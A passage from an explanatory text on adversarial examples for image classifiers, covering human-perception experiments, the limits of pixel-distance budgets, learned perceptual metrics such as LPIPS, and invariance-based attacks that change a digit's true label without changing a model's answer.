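A length of 30 is large by the standards of the field. The pictures had 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. If a perturbation of length 30 changed all of them equally, each would move by 30/√150,528, or about 0.077, which is 20 steps out of 255. If the changes were uneven, 0.077 would be their root-mean-square average, and some values could move much further. For comparison, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. An attacker could also concentrate the perturbation in one place, moving every value in a 69-by-69-pixel patch, about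 a tenth of the picture, by a quarter of the full range. Guo and colleagues note that a perturbation budget above 20 is already enough to paste in another object.

Attacks on networks usually have much smaller budgets, which Gaziv and colleagues put at an ℓ2 length of 3 or less, or about 2 steps per value. The standard ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet, 4 steps, allows ℓ2 lengths up to 6.09. The effect on people was much weaker at small budgets. The share of answers that named the target did not exceed 10% until the length reached about 9, or 6 steps per value. That is already a real shift, even though guessing among nine labels would give 11%, because people were not guessing at random. Someone who clearly sees a dog will rarely answer "crab".

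People were more robust than the networks, but perturbations only had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed those of another network with the same adversarial training.

| Experiment | Training of the networks attacked | Size per value, in steps of 255 | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues, with the later estimate | ordinary | 32 at most | 63 or 71 ms | 4 to 9 points more errors than with flipped perturbations |
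| Veerabadran and colleagues, cats and dogs | ordinary | 32 at most | unlimited | 13.5% errors, against 8.9% with flipped perturbations |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, paired copies | ordinary | 2 at most | unlimited | 52% chose the predicted copy (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | ordinary | about 20 on average | 200 ms | little effect |
| Gaziv and colleagues | adversarial | about 6 on average | 200 ms | about 10% chose the target |
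| Gaziv and colleagues | adversarial | about 20 on average | 200 ms | about 90% left the original class; 60% chose the target |

These differences seem to depend more on the network used to design the perturbation than on the perturbation's size. On the 256 by 256 pictures that Veerabadran and colleagues used, a budget of 16 steps allows ℓ2 lengths up to 27.8, close to 30, yet people made few errors when they labelled those pictures. An attacker can fool an ordinary network with patterns that people do not notice, which Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on these features, so to change its output an attacker probably has to alter features that people also use.

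This also shows that a failed search is weak evidence of stability. If Gaziv and colleagues had tested only the ordinary network, they would have concluded that people are stable at a length of 30. Guo and colleagues similarly found that random noise moved the responses of sites in the monkey's brain much less than their designed perturbations did. At length 1, the effect of the designed perturbations grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days, as the fitted network improved. All such measurements are lower bounds on the worst perturbation's effect. With a more accurate model of human vision, researchers might find perturbations that work at smaller budgets.

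### The crocodile conjecture

These results may seem to refute the crocodile conjecture of Wichmann and Geirhos, which says that no change of at most 0.01 per value could make people see a photograph of bananas as a crocodile. A change within that limit did cause an ordinary network to make this mistake. Wichmann and Geirhos expect people to resist such changes because people recognise objects largely by shape, and tiny changes cannot move an object's outline very far.

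The results are compatible with the conjecture because the experiments used larger perturbations than the conjecture allows. In a picture with 150,528 values, the longest perturbation within the 0.01 limit has an ℓ2 length of 0.01 × √150,528, or 3.88. The perturbations that changed 90% of people's answers were almost eight times as long. Even a perturbation of length 9 must change at least one value by at least 0.023. So none of the perturbations that substantially changed people's labels falls within the conjecture's limit.

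Wichmann and Geirhos describe an experiment that could prove them wrong, in which people look directly at the altered picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". Gaziv and colleagues met these viewing conditions but exceeded Wichmann and Geirhos's limit on the size of the perturbation. Veerabadran and colleagues stayed within the limit with their smallest perturbation, 2 steps out of 255 (about 0.008). But at that size, people showed only a slight preference between two nearly identical copies, which is a much weaker effect than seeing a different object.

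There is some evidence for the conjecture. Every perturbation within the 0.01 limit is also within an ℓ2 budget of 3.88. Gaziv and colleagues tested budgets of 3 and 5, and people chose the target less than 10% of the time at both, even with their best network. This evidence is weak because, as already noted, a better guide than that network might succeed.

The argument that human vision proves robust classification possible holds only if people's labels stay the same at larger perturbation budgets than the conjecture's budget. People's labels do change at an ℓ2 budget of 30. At the usual ImageNet budget, where perturbations have an ℓ2 length of at most 6.09, the experiments found no large effect on people's labels, but they cannot rule one out.

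### When a changed answer is a mistake

If most people call an altered photograph of a dog a cat, either they are wrong or the picture's correct label has changed. Elsayed and colleagues raised this issue about their own results and answered that people with unlimited time would generally still give the original label, so the perturbation had fooled the hurried viewers without changing the true class. They added that anyone trying to fool people with unlimited time will need a better standard of truth than human labelling.

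Their answer suggests a way to apply the judgment account. The correct label is the one a panel gives after looking for as long as it likes. If a hurried viewer says "dog" and the panel says "cat", the viewer has made a mistake. If the panel also says "dog", the correct label has changed and the viewer is right.

Telling whether a perturbation changed a picture's label or some people just misread the picture takes many votes on each picture, as in CIFAR-10H. An average error rate is not enough. In the untimed cat and dog test, 13.5% of answers were wrong by the original labels. Nearly everyone might have gotten the same few pictures wrong, which would mean that the labels of those pictures had changed. Or a few people might have misread each of many pictures, and the original labels would still stand.

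In the 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, only about 10% of answers for pictures with the largest perturbations still named the original class. This average is low enough to show that most answers named something else on at least four-fifths of the pictures. If more than a fifth had kept their original label in at least half of their answers, the average would have been above 10%. Displays of 800 milliseconds still limit viewing time, but people did not return to the original label as viewing time increased. Unless much longer viewing would bring them back, most of these pictures have lost their original label.

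Gaziv and colleagues count these answers as errors because they differ from the label of the unaltered picture. Constant-in-the-ball risk uses the same standard, and by that standard people are highly vulnerable at this budget. Under exact-in-the-ball risk, with the unhurried panel as the labelling oracle, an answer is correct if the panel gives the altered picture the same label.

The new labels are less clear. People chose the target class 60% of the time on average, which could mean that every picture split its viewers 60 to 40. If so, no picture would reach the 70% agreement that Tramèr and colleagues required to count a digit's label as changed. Participants also had to choose one of nine animals, even if they recognised none. When the researchers started from pure noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target class 70% of the time, although for some classes the pictures were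 often unconvincing. The right label for some altered photographs may therefore be "no label" rather than the target class.

Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Similarly, a person can say which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat and still see two omelettes. The question has no correct answer, so the choice is not a mistake, and it does not change the label. The label changes only if people say that the picture shows a cat when they are free to say something else. Changing the other options, as Dujmović and colleagues did, is a practical way to check, because it alters guesses more easily than recognition.

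On the judgment account, one person or a hurried crowd can be wrong about an altered picture, but an unhurried panel cannot, because its answer is what makes the label correct. Some optical illusions do fool almost everyone, but those errors can be checked. When two equal lines look unequal, measuring them with a ruler shows that the viewers are wrong. An altered picture has no animal of its own against which to check the panel's answer.

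## Why pixel distance is not perceptual similarity

In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, perturbations of ℓ2 length 30 changed most people's answers or hardly any, depending on the network used to design them. An ℓp norm measures how far pixel values move, but not where or in what pattern, and both matter a great deal to people. Some large pixel changes are therefore hardly noticeable, while smaller ones can replace the object in the picture.

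### Shifted photographs and a missing goldfinch

Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel gives each pixel its neighbour's value. The photograph looks the same, but its values change sharply wherever it has an edge or a fine texture. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports the distances for two 32 by 32 pixel pictures, a dog and a horse, that other researchers had shifted or rotated slightly. Each still looks much like its original, but at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values changed, and the ℓ2 distance is at least 15.83, more than 30 times the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. Raising every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 10 steps out of 255 makes it slightly lighter, and the ℓ2 length of that change is about 2.2, also above that budget.

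Two changes of the same pixel distance can look very different. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of ℓ2 length 19. They then added random noise of the same length to the original, and the noise was imperceptible. The picture has 150,528 values, so the noise moves each one by only about 12 steps on average on a 0–255 scale, whereas the pineapple concentrates the change where the bird was. A classifier should ignore the noise and respond to the pineapple, but a limit on ℓ2 distance can't separate the two changes because they have the same length.

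A length of 19 is about three times what the standard ImageNet budget permits, so the example does not show that an attacker within that budget could replace a goldfinch. Smaller objects are more vulnerable. An attacker who moves every value in a square patch by half its range can alter about 22 by 22 pixels with a length of 19, and 7 by 7 pixels with a length of 6.09. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the problem will arise in any dataset that contains small objects. They also cite an ℓ∞ example in which a perturbation of 16 steps makes a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. Random noise of the same size does not have this effect.

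### A one-pixel shift on a small grid

A 5-by-5-pixel drawing is enough to show the problem. Each `#` is an inked pixel with value 1, and each dot is a blank pixel with value 0.

```
original 1     shifted 1      added stroke
. . . # .      . . . . #      . # # # .
. . . # .      . . . . #      . . . # .
. . . # .      . . . . #      . . . # .
. . . # .      . . . . #      . . . # .
. . . # .      . . . . #      . . . # .
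```

Shifting the 1 to the right removes ink from five pixels and adds it to five others. Ten values change by 1 each, so the ℓ2 distance is √10, or about 3.16. Adding a stroke at the top turns the 1 into a 7 but changes only two values, so the distance is √2, or about 1.41. The original 1 is therefore more than twice as far from the shifted 1 as from the 7.

Other norms do no better. The ℓ0 norm gives a distance of 10 for the shift and 2 for the stroke, and the ℓ∞ norm gives 1 for both. Making the 1 taller increases the ℓ2 distance for the shift but not for the stroke.

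### Pictures at equal pixel distance

Sharif and colleagues tested 399 people to see whether pictures at similar pixel distances from an original look about equally similar to it. They ran a separate study for each of three norms. In each study, one group saw unaltered pictures, another saw pictures altered to fool a network, and a third saw pictures altered to fool both the network and people. Everyone chose one of ten labels for each picture.

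For the ℓ0 study, a team member edited 75 MNIST digits by hand while watching the network's output, and changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35 per digit. The other two studies used CIFAR-10 and a program that made both kinds of alteration at the same distance. The program kept structural similarity (SSIM) high for pictures that were supposed to look unchanged and low for those meant to mislead people. SSIM is an older measure of image quality that compares local patterns of light and dark and gives identical images a score of 1.

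| Norm and size | Dataset | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, 4 to 5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the share of answers that matched the original label. People who saw the hand-edited digits rated their confidence at 4.19 out of 5 on average, and none of the 75 digits was given its original label by a majority, so these digits had clearly changed class. Average confidence was only about 3 for the CIFAR-10 pictures meant to mislead people, so many of those pictures may have become hard to recognise without looking like another class.

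The CIFAR-10 perturbations were much larger than the standard budgets allow. An ℓ2 length of 6 is twelve times the standard budget, and an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 is about 25/255, compared with the usual limit of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller perturbations might not fool people. Their results show that pixel distance is a poor guide to appearance, but not whether people's labels are stable within the standard budgets.

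Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, point out that people notice a change in a normal-sized picture well before it affects how they classify it. They asked when people first notice, and designed the experiment to test every p-norm at once. If a perturbation moves s values by a steps each, its size in the p-norm is

a · s^(1/p)

Two perturbations that change the same number of pixel values by the same number of steps have the same size under every p-norm. If any p-norm matched perception, people would start to notice both at the same number of steps.

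The participants looked at photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and strengthened a perturbation one step at a time until they could just notice a difference. Of the 68 participants, 42 remained after attention checks. One perturbation of the cat changed 288 red values scattered at random, and the median participant noticed it at 62 steps. Another changed 288 red values around the eyes, and the median participant noticed it at 37 steps. People pay more attention to eyes, but an Lp distance doesn't depend on where the changed values are, so no choice of p can account for the difference.

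The ℓ2 norm was also inconsistent across kinds of perturbation. In the macaw photograph, people noticed a PGD perturbation at a median ℓ2 length of about 4.1, but did not notice a uniform loss of contrast until about 17.3. Of all the measures Sen and colleagues tried, the 3-norm came closest to people's answers, though it did not fit them either. They also surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used p-norms, about half of them because earlier papers had done so.

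SSIM also has problems. Sharif and colleagues found that it gave a slightly transformed picture of a horse a similarity of only 0.36 to the original. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, while one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it scored only 0.77. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected human ratings of how closely attacked pictures resembled their originals, and published them as a test for fifteen similarity measures. They also report that ℓp norms do not correlate with human judgment.

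### Distance-oracle misalignment

Tramèr and colleagues define precisely what it would take for a distance to agree with human labels. A distance is *aligned* with the labelling oracle O if every image is closer to all images that share its label than to any image that does not. That is, whenever O(x) = O(x₁) = y and O(x₂) ≠ y,

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

If this fails for even one set of three images, the distance is misaligned. The drawings above are such a set, with the original 1 as x, the shifted 1 as x₁ and the 7 as x₂.

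Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that gives x a different class:

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) is neither O(x) nor "no label" }

Suppose the 7 is the nearest image to the original 1 that people read as another digit, so ε* is 1.41. Suppose also that a trainer chooses a distance budget and training succeeds completely, so the model classifies every image within that distance of the original as a 1.

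With a budget below 1.41, the model classifies everything in the ball correctly, but the shifted 1 lies outside the ball. The training objective does not prevent the model from misclassifying the shifted 1, so the model may still be too sensitive to changes that do not matter. With a budget of 1.41 or more, the ball includes the 7, and the model classifies it as a 1. The model is then too invariant, because its output stays the same when the correct label changes. Covering the shifted 1 requires a budget of at least 3.16, which guarantees the mistake on the 7.

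The same holds for any misaligned distance. Some image with the same label as the original is at least as far from it as some image with a different label, so a perturbation budget large enough to include the first also includes the second. A *sensitivity-based adversarial example* is a small perturbation that changes the model's answer and is assumed to preserve the true label. An *invariance-based adversarial example* changes the true label but not the model's answer.

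A large budget forces the model to make a mistake, while a small one only fails to rule mistakes out. A model with a small budget could still classify the shifted 1 correctly if, for example, its training data included shifted digits. Misalignment is a reason to keep budgets small and train for other kinds of stability separately. It does not prove that a good classifier is impossible, since the labelling oracle labels all three drawings correctly.

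Sharif and colleagues discuss some possible remedies. One is to set a separate budget for each image. This would avoid forcing wrong answers, but the argument above concerns a single image, so the shifted 1 would still fall outside the budget. Another is to combine several measures. If a perturbation has to be small by every measure, the rule excludes any harmless change that one of them excludes. If one measure is enough, it admits any harmful change that one of them admits. Adding small shifts to an ℓ2 ball helps with shifts, but the researcher has to know in advance which changes are harmless.

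### Building an aligned distance requires solving the classification task

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Suppose someone has an aligned distance for CIFAR-10. They choose one correctly labelled picture from each of the ten classes as a reference. To classify a new picture, they measure its distance to each reference and give it the label of the nearest one.

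This label is always correct. If x is a cat, it shares its label with the reference cat and not with the other nine references, so by the definition of alignment it is closer to the reference cat than to any of the others. Ten labelled pictures and the distance are therefore enough to classify every picture that has a label. This is an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, so all the difficulty must be in building the distance.

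The reverse also holds. Given a perfect classifier f, define

dist(x, x′) = 0 if f(x) = f(x′), and 1 otherwise

Any two cats are then at distance 0, and a cat and a dog are at distance 1, so the distance is aligned. But nobody could use it to find out what a picture shows, because computing it requires knowing the labels.

This 0-or-1 distance also shows how strict the definition is. An aligned distance has to place a close-up of a black cat nearer to a white cat on a distant roof than to a black dog in the same pose. Most people would probably say that the black cat and the black dog look more alike. If so, people's sense of visual similarity is misaligned with the labels they give. Alignment concerns whether two pictures show the same kind of thing, not how much they look alike.

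Robustness research can manage with a distance that only identifies pairs of pictures people cannot tell apart. People have no basis for labelling such pictures differently, so a classifier should treat them alike. This distance need not place every cat near every other cat, and the lemma does not apply to it.

### Learned perceptual metrics

A *perceptual metric* is a distance designed to match how different two images look to people. The best-known example is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It compares what happens inside a neural network when the network processes each image. If φ(x) is the list of the network's internal outputs for image x, rescaled so that large layers do not dominate, then in its simplest form

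LPIPS(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

The full version also adjusts the weight of each output to fit human judgments. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 of these judgments on patches of 64 by 64 pixels. In most cases, a person saw a patch with two distorted versions of it and chose the version closer to the original. Distances based on trained networks matched human judgments much better than SSIM and similar measures did, even when the networks had learned without human labels. Distances based on untrained networks matched them much less well than those based on trained networks.

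"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric", which introduced LPIPS, notes that human similarity may not be a distance. Whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle depends on what the viewer has in mind. The study used small patches partly to keep the meaning of the picture from influencing people's judgments, so LPIPS mainly reflects low-level appearance.

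*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) compared LPIPS with people on a different task, matching a picture reconstructed from a network's internal outputs to one of two options. People and LPIPS ranked the networks similarly, but their scores could differ widely. For one adversarially trained network, people scored 39% and LPIPS scored 4%.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the ℓp ball in adversarial training with a ball defined by LPIPS. Training still minimises the worst-case loss, but over all changes whose LPIPS distance from the original is within the budget. To check that LPIPS matches what people notice, they collected about 14,000 judgments of whether two pictures, shown for one second each, were the same. The pairs came from seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for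 an attack correlated with how often people noticed it (r = 0.94), much more closely than the ℓ2 distance did.

The trained models were tested on 100 ImageNet classes with five attacks that the perceptual training had not used: ℓ∞, ℓ2, small spatial warps, recolouring, and changes to the picture's JPEG compression. The perceptually trained model withstood all five attacks on 32.5% of pictures, compared with 12.3% for a model trained on ℓ2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained on ℓ∞ attacks. Equally noticeable warps and recolourings have very different ℓp sizes but similar LPIPS distances, so a moderate LPIPS budget covers them all, while an ℓp ball would have to be huge to do so.

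The network with broader protection was less accurate on unaltered pictures than an ordinary network (72.6% versus 89.1%), and less accurate under the ℓ∞ attack alone than the model trained against that attack (45.0% versus 55.7%). The protection was also far from complete. When Laidlaw and colleagues searched the LPIPS ball directly with their strongest attack, accuracy fell to 2.4%.

### Attacks on the metrics themselves

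The correlation of 0.94 is between averages for whole attacks, but an attacker looks for individual exceptions. LPIPS has many because it is itself computed by a neural network. *E-LPIPS* (2019) found images that had a small LPIPS distance from the original but looked wildly different. It also found barely visible changes that produced an LPIPS distance about three times the average between two different images in the dataset. The paper proposed averaging the distance over many random transformations of the images, which reduced both problems but did not remove them.

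Other metrics have the same weakness. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) started with pairs of images ranked by their similarity to a third. Imperceptible perturbations reversed many of the rankings given by ℓ2 distance, SSIM, LPIPS and other learned metrics. *LipSim* (2023) found that tiny perturbations could make DreamSim, a more recent metric, assign large distances to images that look identical. The metric it proposes instead uses a network with a built-in Lipschitz bound, which limits how much a small ℓ2 perturbation can change the distance.

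Adversarial training can also make a perceptual metric more robust. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, and used its outputs to measure distance. They tested metrics on NIGHTS, a set of human choices about which of two images is more like a reference image, and let an attacker change each pixel value of the reference by up to 4 steps.

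| Metric | Agrees with people, no attack | Agrees with people, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% |
| R-LPIPS, an adversarially trained LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% |
| The most robust version from *LipSim* | 85.1% | 32.8% |
| Robust CLIP, also trained on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% |

Robust training usually lowers a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, but it raised one CLIP model's agreement with people from 87.2% to 92.3% before any training on human choices. Croce and colleagues suggest that it suppresses non-robust features, leaving those more closely related to what the image shows. The improvement under attack depends on the dataset. On the patches collected for LPIPS, attacks reduced the same robust CLIP metric's agreement with people from 74.7% to 29.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

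The test again relies on the assumption that the label stays the same, in this case that people would make the same choice after the reference image has changed by up to 4 steps per value. That is plausible for so small a change, but researchers are still using a pixel norm to judge the robustness of a metric meant to replace pixel norms.

### Automated measures and human ratings in SCOOTER

Some attacks set no limit on how much the pixels can change. They recolour a picture or recreate it with an image generator, and their inventors claim that people will not notice. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these attacks on 346 people. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

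People noticed all six attacks. The researchers had decided to count an attack as imperceptible if its average rating was within 0.2 of the real photographs' average. The most convincing attack, AdvPP, averaged −0.52, while the real photographs in the same experiment averaged 0.59. The least convincing, a recolouring attack called NCF, averaged −1.69.

Seven automated measures of image quality gave almost the opposite ranking. Their combined score put NCF first by a wide margin and AdvPP second to last. On the Fréchet distance, a common measure of how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, NCF scored best of the six and AdvPP scored worst.

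These measures compare whole collections of images, while LPIPS compares two images, so the result does not show that LPIPS would rank the attacks wrongly. The size of the collections may also have influenced the Fréchet distance. NCF fooled the target network on 92% of the 2,966 photographs and AdvPP on 8%, and the comparison used only the successful images. AdvPP's collection therefore had about 240 images, which can differ from the full set because they show fewer things, however realistic each one looks.

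Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate every picture. It detected most images from the recolouring attacks, but gave AdvPP's images an average of +0.50 and marked only 29% of them as modified. Rating the images from an attack that always succeeded would cost about $5 with GPT-4o, compared with £215 for a human study. They recommend the model only as a rough first check. The study's ratings measure whether a picture looks altered, so even a perfect automated substitute would not show whether its label had changed.

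### What a new metric does to a concentration theorem

A new metric also changes what the impossibility theorems imply. The concentration theorem gives a lower bound on the share of inputs within ε of a classifier's errors. Replacing the ℓ2 distance with LPIPS changes which inputs are within ε, so the old bound no longer applies and a new one must be proved.

In some cases the old proof can be adapted. Suppose that the new distance is never more than K times the ℓ2 distance. Every input within an ℓ2 distance of ε/K from an error is then within ε of it by the new distance. For the Gaussian inputs discussed earlier and an error rate of α, this gives

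R_exact(f) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/K)

With an error rate of 5% and ε = 1.645, the lower bound is 50% if K = 1 but 7% if K = 10. K is probably large for LPIPS, since tiny ℓ2 changes can produce very large LPIPS distances. But a weak lower bound is not evidence of robustness, because an LPIPS ball also includes images that are far apart in the ℓ2 norm, and some of those may be errors that the adapted proof does not count.

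An aligned distance would not remove the difficulty either. Under the 0-or-1 distance, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker exchange a picture for any other picture with the same label. If the classifier makes even one mistake in a class, the attacker can reach it from every picture in that class. With ten equally common classes and an error rate of 5%, the exact-in-the-ball risk ranges from 10%, when all the mistakes fall in one class, to 100%, when every class contains a mistake.

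## Small perturbations that change the true label

The misalignment argument shows that a model trained with too large a perturbation budget must keep its label on some images that people would relabel. Tramèr and colleagues settled whether anyone had trained such a model for handwritten digits. They edited digits within budgets that published models were built to withstand, and asked people what the edited digits were.

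They start from an image x that the classifier f labels correctly, so that f(x) = O(x). An image x* is an *invariance-based adversarial example* within a budget ε if

f(x*) = f(x),  O(x*) ≠ O(x),  O(x*) ≠ ⊥,  ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

People see a new class in x*, but the model still outputs the old one. The third condition excludes images in which people recognise no class, such as a 3 edited into a scribble.

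Such an image adds to a model's exact-in-the-ball risk but not to its constant-in-the-ball risk, so it does not lower robust accuracy.

### From fixed features to a limit on size

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues introduced the idea in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They set no limit on the size of the change, but required a chosen stage of the network to give the same output for both images. That stage could be a hidden layer, the final class scores or just the predicted label.

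To find such pairs, they built an invertible network, whose input can be reconstructed exactly from its output. For an ImageNet photograph, the network classifies using only 1,000 of its output numbers, the class scores. The researchers combined the class scores of one photograph with the remaining output numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same class scores as the first. The network was competitive for its time, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet, against 30.4% for the widely used ResNet-18. The researchers also used a gradient search to produce similar images for an ordinary network, ResNet-152.

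Jacobsen and colleagues blamed the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label. Once the network has enough, using the rest of what people see does not lower the loss.

Without a limit on the size of the perturbation, the same image can illustrate either excessive sensitivity or excessive invariance. Suppose a network classifies an image that looks like a terrier as a goose. Compared with a photograph of a terrier, the image shows that the network is too sensitive, because its prediction changed though the animal did not. Compared with a photograph of a goose, it shows that the network is too invariant, because its prediction stayed the same though the animal changed. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the two cases differ only in the choice of reference image.

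In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) moved a photograph of a goose step by step towards one of a Scottish terrier, removing from each step the part that would have lowered the network's confidence in "goose". For an ordinary ResNet-50, the largest difference in any value between the final image and the target photograph averaged only 0.046, so the final images were also ordinary adversarial examples of the target. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the average was 0.746, far outside its training budget of 4/255, or 0.016. Adversarial training had moved the errors farther from the target photographs, but it had also made the network more invariant overall. Across mixtures of a photograph with two of its altered versions, the adversarially trained network's confidence in the original class averaged 0.83, compared with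 0.56 for the ordinary network.

Tramèr and colleagues added the size limit because they study only the model's final answer. Without a limit, the attack would be trivial, since one could attack an 8 by using any unaltered test digit that the model misreads as an 8. The limit keeps the altered image within the region where the model's makers wanted the label to stay the same.

Very large changes usually destroy an image before they turn it into something else. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 pictures by an ℓ2 length of up to 16, which is 32 times the standard budget, while keeping the network's answer fixed. The network gave the original label every time, with almost full confidence. In a pilot with five people, only 8% of answers at the largest size named the original class, and 83% were "cannot tell". Random noise of the same length reduced people's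 accuracy about as much. The network confidently labels pictures that people see as noise, but most of these pictures fail the definition's third condition.

### A task whose correct labels need no people

The first bounded attacks appeared in Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, a preprint by the five researchers who wrote the 2020 paper. It includes an artificial task in which a formula gives the correct label. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to predict which sphere the point is on. The classifier they studied measures distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates, yet it is almost perfect on random test points.

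An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and increase the ten coordinates that the classifier ignores until the point lies on the outer sphere. This changes the correct label but not the classifier's answer. With a point on the outer sphere, the attacker can instead shift some of its length into the ignored coordinates. The point stays on the outer sphere, so its correct label doesn't change, but the classifier places it on the inner one.

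Neither attack works on the other sphere. Someone who tested only for excessive sensitivity would conclude that the classifier handles the inner sphere perfectly.

### How to turn an 8 into a 3

No formula gives the correct label for real digits, so the researchers relied on the training set, which already contains thousands of images that people read as other digits.

For the ℓ0 version, their program takes every training digit whose label differs from the original's and makes copies that people should still read the same way. It rotates the copies by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, slants them and resizes them. It then picks the copy that differs from the original in the fewest pixels. For one 8 in the test set, that copy was a 3.

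Many of the differences between the two digits do not affect the label, because handwriting varies from person to person. The program therefore marks the pixels that differ by more than half the range, groups them into clusters, and applies every possible subset of the clusters to the original, so three clusters give eight candidates. A generative network trained on digits scores how plausible each candidate is as a member of its class, so people do not have to inspect them all. In the example, one of the three clusters was enough to turn the 8 into a 3. This last stage halved the number of changed pixels. Successful edits changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels.

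The ℓ∞ version is simpler. The researchers chose target digits that tend to give convincing results, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, and the program moved every pixel as far towards the target as the budget allowed. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 can darken a blank pixel from 0 to 0.4 and fade an inked one from 1 to 0.6, so any stroke they add is fainter than any stroke they try to remove. With a budget of 0.5, both pixels could reach 0.5, and the attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey.

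One of the researchers also edited 50 randomly chosen test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget. None of these methods uses a model, so the same edited digits and human labels can be used to test any number of models.

### What people read in the edited digits

The 40-person panel described earlier judged the edits, and 70% agreement on a new label counted as success.

| Edit | Budget | Edits that changed the label |
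|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Automated, ℓ0 | about 26 pixels | 55% |
| Automated, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 88% |

The figure of 55% is slightly too high under the 70% rule. Tramèr and colleagues also report that 34 of the 100 ℓ0 images kept their label and that people reached no consensus on 18, so 55 changed labels would bring the total to 107. In the text of the 2019 preprint, the number of changed labels is 48, which brings the total to 100, and the number for ℓ∞ at 0.3 is 14. The higher figures may count every image whose most common answer changed, whether or not that answer reached 70%.

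Each edited image also received few votes. Forty people each judged 50 edited digits, giving 2,000 answers across at least 350 images, or fewer than six per image on average. CIFAR-10H has about 50 per image. A stray click could move an individual digit across the threshold, but stray clicks could hardly have moved enough digits to produce the 88% figure.

If people's label changes somewhere in the ball around at least 21% of test digits, a classifier that always agreed with people would have a robust accuracy of at most 79% at a budget of 0.3 (or 86% with the stricter count of 14). Tramèr and colleagues measured 92% for a network with PGD adversarial training, so part of that score must come from digits that the network would get wrong if people labeled the perturbed images.

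### Models that keep the old label

To measure those errors directly, Tramèr and colleagues ran several models on the edited images that had changed people's answers and counted how often each model gave the new label. One of these models, ABS, learns what each class of digit looks like and picks the class that best explains an image. Binary-ABS does the same after turning every pixel fully black or white.

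| Model | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement with people, edits at 0.3 | Agreement with people, edits at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 8% |
| PGD adversarial training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 16% |

All four models labelled 99% of unedited digits correctly. The two with high robust accuracy never gave the new label for edits of size 0.3. Agreement with the new label is higher at 0.4 because larger edits are also more likely to change a model's answer. Edits of that size are outside the adversarially trained network's training budget, so a changed answer there does not contradict its claimed robustness.

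The pattern was similar for ℓ0 edits. The undefended network agreed with people on 80% of them, while the models most robust to ℓ0 attacks agreed on 27% to 47%.

The comparison with the undefended network is weaker than it looks in the table, because only about 21 edits succeeded at 0.3, and the network's 33% is only seven images. A different undefended network, tested in the preprint, matched the human labels on none of the ℓ∞ edits and on 54% of the ℓ0 edits, no better than the adversarially trained network's 56%. So some undefended networks are evidently as invariant as robust ones.

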